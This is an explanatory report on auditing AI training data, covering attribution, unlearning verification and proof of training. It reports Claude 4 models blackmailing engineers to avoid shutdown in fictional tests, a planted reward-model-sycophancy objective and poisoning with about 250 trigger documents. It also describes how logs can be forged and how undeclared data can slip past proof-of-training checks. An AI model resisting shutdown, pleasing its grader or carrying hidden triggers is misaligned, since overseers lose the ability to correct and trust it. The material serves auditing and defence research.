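Estimates for bad behaviour have been less impressive so far. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. They then scored each example's influence, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times with different random choices.

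Removing a random fifth of the training data made almost no difference to the rate of misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The influence scores were therefore informative, but removing a small group of examples would not have eliminated the misalignment. Training on a random 5 percent of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. A court or regulator that asked which example was responsible would be misled if it were given the highest-ranked ones.

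A simpler tool, an ordinary harmfulness classifier, may also be better at finding harmful training examples. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good advice with bad, a classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and more accurately than the influence scores did. An auditor could use a classifier to find the harmful examples and attribution to estimate which of them influenced the model's behaviour. The influence scores worked best on the model they were calculated from and were a rougher guide to other models, so a custodian would need to keep the weights of the model under investigation and could not rely on a smaller substitute.

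### An auditing game

Another way to test whether investigators can find the cause of a fault is to plant the fault, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* identifies the planted objective as reward model sycophancy, a tendency to please the model that scores answers in reinforcement learning. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

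How the objective was trained into the model affects what an auditor should look for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, in which a language model writes documents that resemble pretraining text and the developer trains another model on them. It also mentions that, in the auditing game, fine-tuning on some of a character's traits brought out the rest. A model trained this way can therefore do things that none of its training examples demonstrate. An auditor who searched only for examples of the bad behaviour could miss the documents that describe the character behind it.

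The game is good evidence that access matters, but the successful team had both the data and the weights, so it doesn't show how much each helped. Later work shows that the data isn't always necessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One language model describes the activations, a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Some AI agents that used this tool to investigate the model from the auditing game found the cause without seeing the model's training data. But The Decoder reports that only 12 percent of runs succeeded, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions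 sometimes contain false details.

The results apply only partly to a frontier corpus. Players in an auditing game know that there is something to find, and the game's designers know when somebody has found it. A real auditor would have neither advantage, and would be searching billions of documents that nobody had written with the fault in mind. The game is a poor guide to behaviour that arises from thousands of weak influences in pretraining. It is more useful for fine-tuning data, which is small enough to search in full and which developers choose deliberately.

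### Poisoned documents

A planted fault could also come from an attacker. In data poisoning, somebody puts documents online, or into a fine-tuning dataset, in the hope that a developer will train on them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

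The poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest models. Random sampling is already inefficient for finding leftover hazardous material, and it is almost useless for finding poisoned documents this rare. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of 250 poisoned documents in Olmo 3's web data, an auditor would have to read about 38 million documents, and more in a larger corpus.

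An auditor who knows the trigger phrase can look up every document that contains it. The documents' addresses and dates might help establish who planted them and which other developers had collected them. An auditor who has seen only the bad output could try attribution. An auditor with neither clue would have to look for unusual clusters of documents. Even that may fail, because Souly and colleagues cite a poisoning method in which the attacker's desired response never appears in the training data.

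The threat to finished products is less certain. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not establish whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data would survive realistic fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Fine-tuning data can also be poisoned, and the number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

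For some of these experiments, the team started from a checkpoint halfway through the training of Pythia, an open family of models, and continued training with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. They could do this because Pythia's developers had released the code, the checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. An auditor with the same materials could start from the last checkpoint before a suspicious batch and continue training with and without that batch. This would take far less compute than a full run. But it works best when the suspicious documents are close together in the training order, and documents from a web crawl would usually be scattered.

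### Harmless-looking data

In all these cases, an investigator could in principle recognise something in the training examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an exception called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains and repeats the experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on the lists becomes more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal. An auditor could read every training example and find nothing about animals.

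Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The preference passed to the student only when the addition was of intermediate size, and it did not pass when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. When the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 13 percent.

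This makes subliminal learning less of a threat to tracing than it first appeared, but the threat remains. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. Developers also commonly train models on the output of teacher models.

Preserved data would still help if the custodian also kept the models. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work that located the signal in the tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions. When the researchers excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. An auditor with the teacher, the student's original weights and the training data could run the same comparison, even though the data looks innocent. A fresh set of lists from the same teacher would not be an adequate substitute, because Nief and colleagues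 found that the random choices made while generating the lists affected the result much more than those made during training.

### Habits learned from rewards

A habit learned in reinforcement learning may come from a reward that favoured some answers over others, rather than from a faulty document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one such habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that most uses of the word were in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin".

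Staff then compared reinforcement learning answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers that did not, using the same tasks. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. The company also found that the words became more common during training even without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the rewarded answers went into later fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

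An auditor who searched only the pretraining data would have found goblins in fairy tales, but not the reason the model kept mentioning them. The useful evidence was the saved answers and their scores, which a developer could easily discard after training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it could not be used to test the remedy. With the right checkpoint, tasks and reward code, an auditor could repeat the Nerdy training without the faulty reward and see whether the habit still developed. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to count. A tendency to hide mistakes from users would be much harder to measure in millions of transcripts, though an auditor could still compare rewarded and unrewarded answers in the same way.

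### Russian replies and blackmail

Anthropic has traced a simpler fault to particular training examples. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. With their activation tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker on weak evidence. It still replied in Russian to one English prompt when the researchers changed the word "vodka" to "champagne". The tool's descriptions led them to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

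Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that this data caused the behaviour. This is very plausible, since the examples teach exactly the mistake the model made. Retraining the model without them would show whether it is true. The case also shows why a tool for examining the model does not replace the data, because the researchers used the tool to learn what to look for and then confirmed it by finding the examples.

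The origin of a more serious behaviour is less clear. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining because its safety training had not covered such situations. They now think the second is largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests required the model to act on its own with software tools. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests it was drawing on general expectations about how an AI behaves.

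To test the explanation further, the team trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement, which is evidence against the idea that rewards caused the problem.

Anthropic went further in public, saying it believed "the original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). The influence of the Hal scene on the older 52-billion-parameter model fits that account. Adding good stories helped, but that does not show that bad stories caused the blackmail. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the bad stories in their pretraining data and comparing the results. Small models might not be capable enough to show the behaviour, so a convincing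 test could require a model close to the size of the original.

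## Would a preserved corpus help to verify unlearning?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Suppose the investigators find the web page with the dangerous dose, and the developer announces that it has removed the page's effect from the model. An outsider who asks about the drug and gets the right dose learns little, because the developer may have trained the model only to answer that question safely. To verify unlearning, an auditor has to compare the changed model with one that was never trained on the page, and such a model usually doesn't exist. With a preserved corpus, the auditor could train one without the page, or at least a smaller substitute.

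### Retraining as the standard

Researchers call the data to unlearn the forget set, and the rest of the corpus the retain set. The reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because two such models would differ by chance, the formal definition compares probabilities. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. D is the corpus, F is the forget set and D∖F is the retain set. A(D∖F) is the model that comes from training on the retain set, and U(D, F) is the model that comes from training on everything and then unlearning F. The small numbers ε and δ set how close the match must be. Let S be all the models that recite a certain home address, and suppose that retraining without the address produces such a model 1 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ =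 0.001, unlearning may produce one at most 1.2 percent of the time.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) note in *The Measure of Deception* that most unlearning methods aim only to produce a model that resembles one retrained without the data, and that retraining remains the rigorous solution. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nearly all the methods backed by a mathematical proof were developed for simpler models, such as classifiers, and do not transfer directly to generative ones. Testing whether a method meets the definition of unlearning would take a great many retrained models, so in practice researchers train a few and compare some of their behaviour.

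Retraining a frontier model even once is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. Thousands of people might ask for deletions from the same model, though Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could handle many requests in one run. A developer that is about to train a successor from scratch can leave out the forget set at almost no extra cost, but this doesn't change the model already in use. Retraining is much cheaper when the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can start again from the pretrained checkpoint.

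### Records, outputs and capabilities

"Unlearning" can refer to several goals, and a developer can achieve one without the others. The definition above describes removing the influence of particular records. The corpus matters most for this goal because it contains the records, the near-duplicates that should be removed with them, and the retain set for training a reference model.

A film studio usually wants a model to stop producing certain kinds of output. Bogen and colleagues explain that even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the model might still draw something that resembles him, because it generalises from other material. A filter can block such pictures without changing the model's weights. An auditor tests whether an output has been suppressed by trying to get the model to produce it, and the corpus helps mainly by supplying passages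 that the model might recite.

Safety researchers often want to remove a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a bioweapon. A capability doesn't correspond to a specific set of records, because a model may develop it by combining information from thousands of ordinary papers. An auditor with the corpus could look for the documents that teach it and train small models without them, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The auditor could then see roughly how a model without the knowledge behaves under attack, which is a better standard for judging unlearning than a low test score.

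### A deleted article

Suppose a local newspaper reports that police have arrested a dentist for fraud. Prosecutors later drop the case, the newspaper takes the article down, and the dentist asks an AI developer to make its model unlearn the article. The corpus might hold all the texts about the case.

| Text | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| The article | By its address or an exact match |
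| A forum post that quotes two paragraphs | By searching for shared runs of words |
| A Portuguese translation | By searching for similar meaning |
| A two-sentence summary in a newsletter | By the dentist's name or by meaning |
| A question and answer that a teacher model wrote from the summary | By searching the fine-tuning data for the name |
| A report that prosecutors dropped the case | By the dentist's name |

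If the developer deletes only the article and retrains from scratch, it has satisfied the definition, but users may still learn about the arrest from the model. The forget set would then be incomplete, and only someone with the corpus can find what is missing. Searching by wording alone would underestimate how much of the information remains in the corpus. *WaterDrum* (2025), a paper on measuring unlearning, reports scores for GPT-4's paraphrases of one set of documents. On scales where an exact copy scores 1, the paraphrases scored 0.97 for similarity of meaning but only 0.69 for overlap of wording.

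A model may also recite the article after a successful deletion. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports an experiment with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that shared a run of n tokens with them, and retrained. The new models still completed some of the passages, either because shorter fragments remained in the data or because the text was easy to predict. An auditor with the corpus could search for those fragments to determine which explanation applied.

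Deleting too much is also a mistake. The dentist would probably want the model to keep the report that prosecutors dropped the case, even though it mentions the arrest. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that tests with a narrow retain set make unlearning look better than it is. After making a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the researchers also asked it about related and similar-sounding subjects, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. These wider questions exposed a good deal of lost knowledge. In the dentist's case, an auditor could use the real retain set to write similar questions about his colleagues, his town and other people with his name.

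*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on several paraphrases of each fact unlearned it more effectively than models fine-tuned on only one wording. An auditor who knows how often and in what forms the arrest appeared in the corpus would therefore have some idea of how hard it should be to remove.

### The right comparison

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show that a test can be badly misleading without a proper reference. They fine-tuned two small models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 records at a time, and then retrained them without 200 of those records. They used a membership test to compare the 200 with records outside the fine-tuning data. Investigators commonly take a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, as a sign that a model has forgotten the records.

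For one model and a set of book passages, the retrained version scored 0.257, which would mean it had failed to forget passages it was never fine-tuned on. The comparison passages came from a different population of books, so the score partly reflected differences between the books. When Gulati and Wunder compared against unseen passages from the same source as the forget set, the score rose to 0.523. An auditor of a frontier model would need similarly matched documents, which the developer could provide by setting aside a random sample of documents that had passed every filter and never training on them.

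Using a reliable comparison, they required an unlearned model to pass several checks at once. The membership score had to be near 0.5, and the forget set had to become harder to predict by at least half as much as it did after retraining. The retain set had to change little, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10 percent. They tried three common unlearning methods, and none passed at any setting. Four settings of one method reached a good average membership score, but only by damaging the model so badly that perplexity on the retained records rose to at least 12 times its previous level. The study covers small models and fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show that the methods must fail on a larger model.

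For pretraining data, the closest equivalent is a pair of smaller models, one trained with the relevant texts and one without. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs on up to 500 billion tokens, with both models in a pair having either 1 or 8 billion parameters. They added passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair, some once and others up to 256 times. None of the unlearning methods they tried made that model match the one trained without the added texts.

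A custodian could do the same with a sample of a frontier corpus, but the results would need adjusting. Wei and colleagues found that a text appearing once is memorised more strongly in a small corpus than in a large one, so a reference model trained on a small sample may exaggerate how much the frontier model remembers. Larger models generally memorise more, so using a smaller reference model may have the opposite effect. They also found that models can forget texts that appear early in training and never again. An auditor would therefore want the training order as well as the texts, so that the dentist's article appears at about the same point in the smaller run.

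### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning may make knowledge harder to access without removing it from the model. Much of the evidence comes from WMDP, the benchmark that supplied O'Brien and colleagues with their biology questions. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes fine-tuning versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model, after three methods had been used to remove their biology knowledge. The models regained nearly all of their performance on the biology questions within 200 training steps of eight examples each. One method was more resistant to fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on harmless papers about related biology reversed its effect. The models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data from the start resisted fine-tuning for far longer.

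*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. After brief retraining, models unlearned with RMU, a standard method, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, and those unlearned with an adaptive version of it regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

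The weakness may not be permanent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes it to methods that change the main patterns in a model's internal representations but barely change the minor ones. Further training easily restores the main patterns. A new method that targets the minor patterns resisted relearning better on the WMDP benchmark.

These experiments can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so they may reteach the subject rather than uncover knowledge that remained. The remedy is to give a retrained reference model the same extra training. If the unlearned model regains 30 points and the reference model gains 10, only the remaining 20 points suggest that deleted knowledge survived.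 *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store facts as a network of linked items, found that even the retrained model recovered some of the deleted facts. Nobody can train this reference model without the retain set.

A change of format can also bring knowledge back. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, reviewed twelve methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate the methods' success because they miss what a model writes in free-form answers. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that when a method removed a fact in one of 174 combinations of language and script, it blocked fewer than 20 percent of the other routes to that fact, such as asking in Hindi and answering in English, as fully as the original one. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), however, reports that rewording a question changed the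 results for forgotten knowledge by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points and rarely brought it back. An auditor should probably put more effort into testing other languages than paraphrases, and the corpus would show which languages the material appeared in.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's weights, because training with the data and training without it can lead to the same weights. In the one-weight drug model, four good pages and one bad one led to an answer of 20 mg, but five pages that each give 20 mg would too, so someone who sees only the 20 can't tell whether the bad page was in the training data.

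The argument extends to the training log, which records the weights at each step and the batch of examples used to update them. For each update, the training program averages the changes computed from each example in the batch. A dishonest developer can replace every batch in the log that contains the dentist's article with one that lacks it but gives almost the same average. The model stays unchanged. A verifier who reruns the logged steps gets almost the same weights and concludes that the model was never trained on the article. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

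Large batches make forging easier, because averages of many examples tend to be alike. If a batch contains b examples drawn at random, and σ² is the variance of the weight changes that single examples produce, the probability that the batch's average change lies at least a distance t from the overall average is at most σ²/(bt²). A batch ten times as large cuts this limit to a tenth. Thudi and colleagues tried the attack on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended about 0.000001 away from the logged weights. They conclude that a developer can make only one auditable claim about unlearning, which is that it ran a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check this claim.

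Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to catch than they first seemed. Repeating a training step on different hardware also gives slightly different weights, because of rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these natural errors and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier with the log can therefore set the tolerance to allow only for rounding. They also cite earlier work by Baluta and colleagues, who argued for allowing no error, but this is realistic only if the verifier has the original hardware and software. Dixit and colleagues prove, for simple models and for others under certain assumptions, that data points that can imitate a given example are extremely rare, so a forger would have to use unusual data that statistical tests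 could detect.

Custody would help mainly because the custodian could hold the original log before anybody asks for a deletion, so a log forged after the request wouldn't match it. Thudi and colleagues object that locking the log isn't enough, because a developer can always create a new one. It could even carry out a real training run on substitutes chosen to have the article's effect. But a custodian could compare the new run with the old one and ask why the batches had changed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can commit in advance to the random seed for training. If the seed also fixes the order of the data, the developer can't pick convenient batches later. For cases where the developer won't show anyone the data, *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers cryptographic proofs of unlearning with defences against two known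 kinds of forgery.

With these records, an auditor could be fairly confident that a developer had retrained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning is harder to verify, because the auditor can use the records to confirm that the developer ran the method it described, but not that the method works. To test that, the auditor still has to attack the model and compare it with a reference. Research on both sides of the forging debate has mostly used small models, and the very large batches in frontier training make forging easier.

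### Keeping what someone asked to have deleted

All of these checks require the custodian to keep the forget set, which is the material that somebody wanted gone. A publisher who objects to a model reciting its articles may not mind a sealed copy. But the dentist wanted the record of his arrest to disappear, and the custodian would instead keep a copy with the files of everyone else who had made such a request. This collection would be more sensitive than the corpus it came from, because the private documents would already be separated from billions of ordinary ones. Some illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, should not go into the archive at all, even if leaving it out weakens the audit.

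The old weights are a problem too, since a model that memorised the article is another copy of it. Gulati and Wunder found that someone with the models from before and after retraining could rank deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly. With one deleted record for every hundred others, they estimate that between 37 and 79 percent of the records flagged by their best two detectors would be actual deletions. Comparing the models this way is useful to an auditor, but also to an insider who wants to know who asked to be forgotten. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes building a clear signal of deletion into the unlearned model that only an auditor with internal access can read.

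Sealing the forget set limits the audit least. The custodian encrypts it, splits the key with another body such as a privacy regulator, and lets auditors run approved tests that return only scores. Auditors could still train reference models and search for near-duplicates, but they couldn't read a doubtful match to see whether it was about the same dentist. The data would also still exist, which may be the dentist's only objection.

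A custodian could keep only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each record, instead of the text. If the dentist still has a copy of the article, the auditor can compute its hash and confirm that the article was in the forget set and that no identical copy remains in the retain set. Changing one letter changes the hash completely, so the auditor would miss the forum quotation, the translation and the summary. Nobody can train a model on hashes or use them to measure how well a model predicts the missing text. Unless the custodian mixes in a secret key, an attacker can also recover short items such as phone numbers by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

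With an expiry date, the custodian keeps the forget set until the auditor has finished, then destroys it along with the old weights. The custodian can keep the reference model indefinitely, since that model was never trained on the data. But if somebody later discovers a new way to recover unlearned knowledge, the auditor will no longer have the text to test it with. A language model could write similar texts from a rough description as a substitute. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) examines using such texts to perform unlearning, rather than to test it. With these texts, the auditor might find out whether the model retains information about the arrest, but not whether it can reproduce the article word for word.

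Developers could also include records of invented people in the training data, much as Wei and colleagues did with their biographies, and unlearn them together with the real ones. The custodian could keep the invented records indefinitely without harming anyone, and future auditors could try every new attack on them. The developer must not know which records are invented when it unlearns them, or it could take more care with those than with the real ones. That would be difficult to arrange because the developer also has to train on the invented records, so an outside supplier would need to deliver them mixed in with ordinary documents.

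## How would anyone know that the deposited corpus is the real one?

A developer that trained on pirated books has a reason to deposit a corpus without them. It could also leave out transcripts in which the model was rewarded for dangerous behaviour, or hand over an earlier model's data by mistake. An auditor who searched such a deposit would find nothing wrong, and the developer could then cite the clean result in its defence, so a false deposit could be worse than none.

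An auditor needs evidence for four claims: that nobody has changed the files since the deposit, that whoever stores them still has them all, that the developer trained the model on them, and that it trained the model on nothing else. Well-understood cryptography that needs little computation can verify the first two. The two claims about training are much harder to prove, and researchers have so far run the methods for doing so only on models much smaller than frontier models.

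### Fingerprints for a whole corpus

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, typically 32 bytes long however large the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer publishes the corpus's hash on the day of the deposit, anyone with access to the corpus can recompute it later and detect a change.

If the 150-terabyte corpus had only one fingerprint, an auditor would have to read all of it to check a single document. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in layers. Here is one for a corpus of four files, with made-up fingerprints shortened to four characters.

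| File | Its fingerprint | Fingerprint of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 7c1e | 5be2 | e86a |
| Books | a940 | 5be2 | e86a |
| Computer code | 03f8 | 91c7 | e86a |
| Fine-tuning examples | d25b | 91c7 | e86a |

The developer hashes 7c1e and a940 together to get 5be2, and 03f8 and d25b together to get 91c7. Hashing those two results together gives the root, e86a, which is all the developer has to publish. An auditor who wants to check the code file hashes it, gets 03f8, and asks the custodian for d25b and 5be2. If hashing up the tree gives e86a, the file is the one the developer deposited. The number of extra values grows slowly with the size of the corpus. For Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, the auditor would need 32, or about a kilobyte in total.

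The published root is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of the corpus without revealing them. To protect short records from guessing, developers can add a secret random number to each one before hashing it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning that uses a 256-bit number for this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a tree in which each entry covers the example's text, source and licence, along with a fingerprint of how the developer prepared it. A developer that had committed to such a tree couldn't later change the recorded source of a pirated book. But it could have recorded a false source, or committed to an entirely false corpus, from the start.

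### Checking that the files still exist

Someone who saved a file's fingerprint can still produce it after deleting the file. A fingerprint therefore doesn't prove that the data still exists, which matters if the custodian rents storage from a cloud company, or holds only the keys while the developer keeps the data. The custodian could periodically download and hash the whole corpus, but at this size that would be slow and wasteful.

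*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) introduces a check that takes less work, called a proof of retrievability. Before handing over a file, its owner adds error-correcting data so that the file can be rebuilt after small losses. The owner then encrypts the file, adds random check blocks and shuffles everything, so that the storage company can't tell the check blocks from the rest. From time to time, the owner asks for some of the check blocks by position. If the company has lost a fifth of the file, about a fifth of its answers will be wrong, so a few hundred requests will almost certainly expose the loss. The check will probably miss a loss of three bits, but the owner can repair that damage.

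In the worked example, a 2-gigabyte file is given a million check blocks and grows by about 15 percent in total. If the company corrupts half a percent of the file, the chance that the owner can't recover it is below 1 in 200,000, and a request for 1,000 check blocks reveals the damage at least 71.3 percent of the time. After 12 such requests, the chance of having missed the damage is below one in a million. Each check block works only once, so the supply would last almost three years at one request a day. In one variant, the owner removes this limit by attaching a short authentication code to each group of blocks.

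*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that samples ordinary blocks at random. If 1 percent of a corpus were missing, a sample of 460 blocks would include at least one missing block 99 percent of the time, however large the corpus. As Juels and Kaliski acknowledge, neither their method nor this one can force anyone to hand over the data, so a company could pass every check and then refuse to release it.

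A 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would apply the same idea to the weights of retired models. A developer would register a fingerprint of the weights and regularly post a short proof that it still held the matching file, without making another copy that could be stolen. The proposal acknowledges that a lab could register a file of zeros and keep that instead. To rule this out, someone independent would have to examine the weights at the start or compare the stored model's answers with old records of its answers.

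Anthropic has pledged to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The pledge is useful for later audits, many of which need the old weights. However, it doesn't cover the training data, and outsiders have no proof that the company is keeping the pledge.

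A dishonest developer would deposit billions of genuine documents and leave out a few million, which would be much harder to detect than a file of zeros.

### Proof of training data

To connect a corpus to a model, an auditor has to look at the training run. Choi and colleagues describe a six-step procedure for this, which they call proof of training data.

1. The developer hashes every training example, then hashes all the fingerprints together with a short random number. The result is a seed that determines the model's starting weights, the order of the data and which examples to hold back from training.
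2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints along the way, and gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
3. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that it gives the reported starting weights and order.
4. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the auditor samples about 1 percent of the examples and tests whether the model had just learned them.
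5. The auditor looks for segments where the weights moved unusually far or where performance on the held-back examples suddenly changed.
6. The auditor retrains the suspicious segments, along with some random ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed ties the order to the exact contents of the corpus. If the developer removes one book after training, the seed changes, which changes the whole order, and the saved checkpoints no longer match it.

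The test in step 4 relies on a model getting briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. Suppose that from one checkpoint to the next, the model's loss, or prediction error, stays at 3.0 on the held-back examples but falls from 3.0 to 2.9 on the examples the developer says it used in that interval. The extra improvement suggests that the model was trained on those examples at that point. The effect fades as training continues, so the auditor can check the order of the data as well as its contents.

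Retraining never gives exactly the same weights on ordinary hardware, so in step 6 the auditor has to allow for some error:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the reported checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the checkpoint the auditor gets by retraining the segment. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. To decide whether 2 percent is too much, the auditor can retrain the segment several times and measure how far apart those runs finish.

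Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tried the memory test on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The test's signal was clearer in larger models but weakened towards the end of training. The new checks used 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues also simulated several ways to cheat.

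| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the data used before the join | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data supposedly used to reach them |
| Claims to have trained on more data than it did | Too many of the claimed examples look new to the model |
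| Adds a lot of undeclared data to one segment | The weights move too far, and retraining gives a different result |
| Adds a little undeclared data to a few segments | Often nothing |

The last row shows the method's most serious weakness. The memory test can't find undeclared examples, because the auditor has no copy of them to test. Retraining can reveal them, but only if the auditor picks the right segment and the difference is larger than the hardware noise. Even a small amount of undeclared data can matter, since the poisoning experiments showed that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect such triggers or copyright violations. A developer might also escape detection by making small direct changes to the weights or by reporting false settings. And the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning,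 because the data doesn't exist when the developer has to choose the seed.

Random sampling makes up for the weakness only if the auditor samples a lot. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks 10 of 200 training steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding a single false step. The chance of finding at least one is 23 percent if five steps are false and 41 percent if ten are.

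### Getting rid of the noise

If an honest rerun gave exactly the same weights, the auditor wouldn't need any tolerance, and one undeclared document would show. Rounding prevents this because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that kept three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same processor can give different results when it schedules the work differently.

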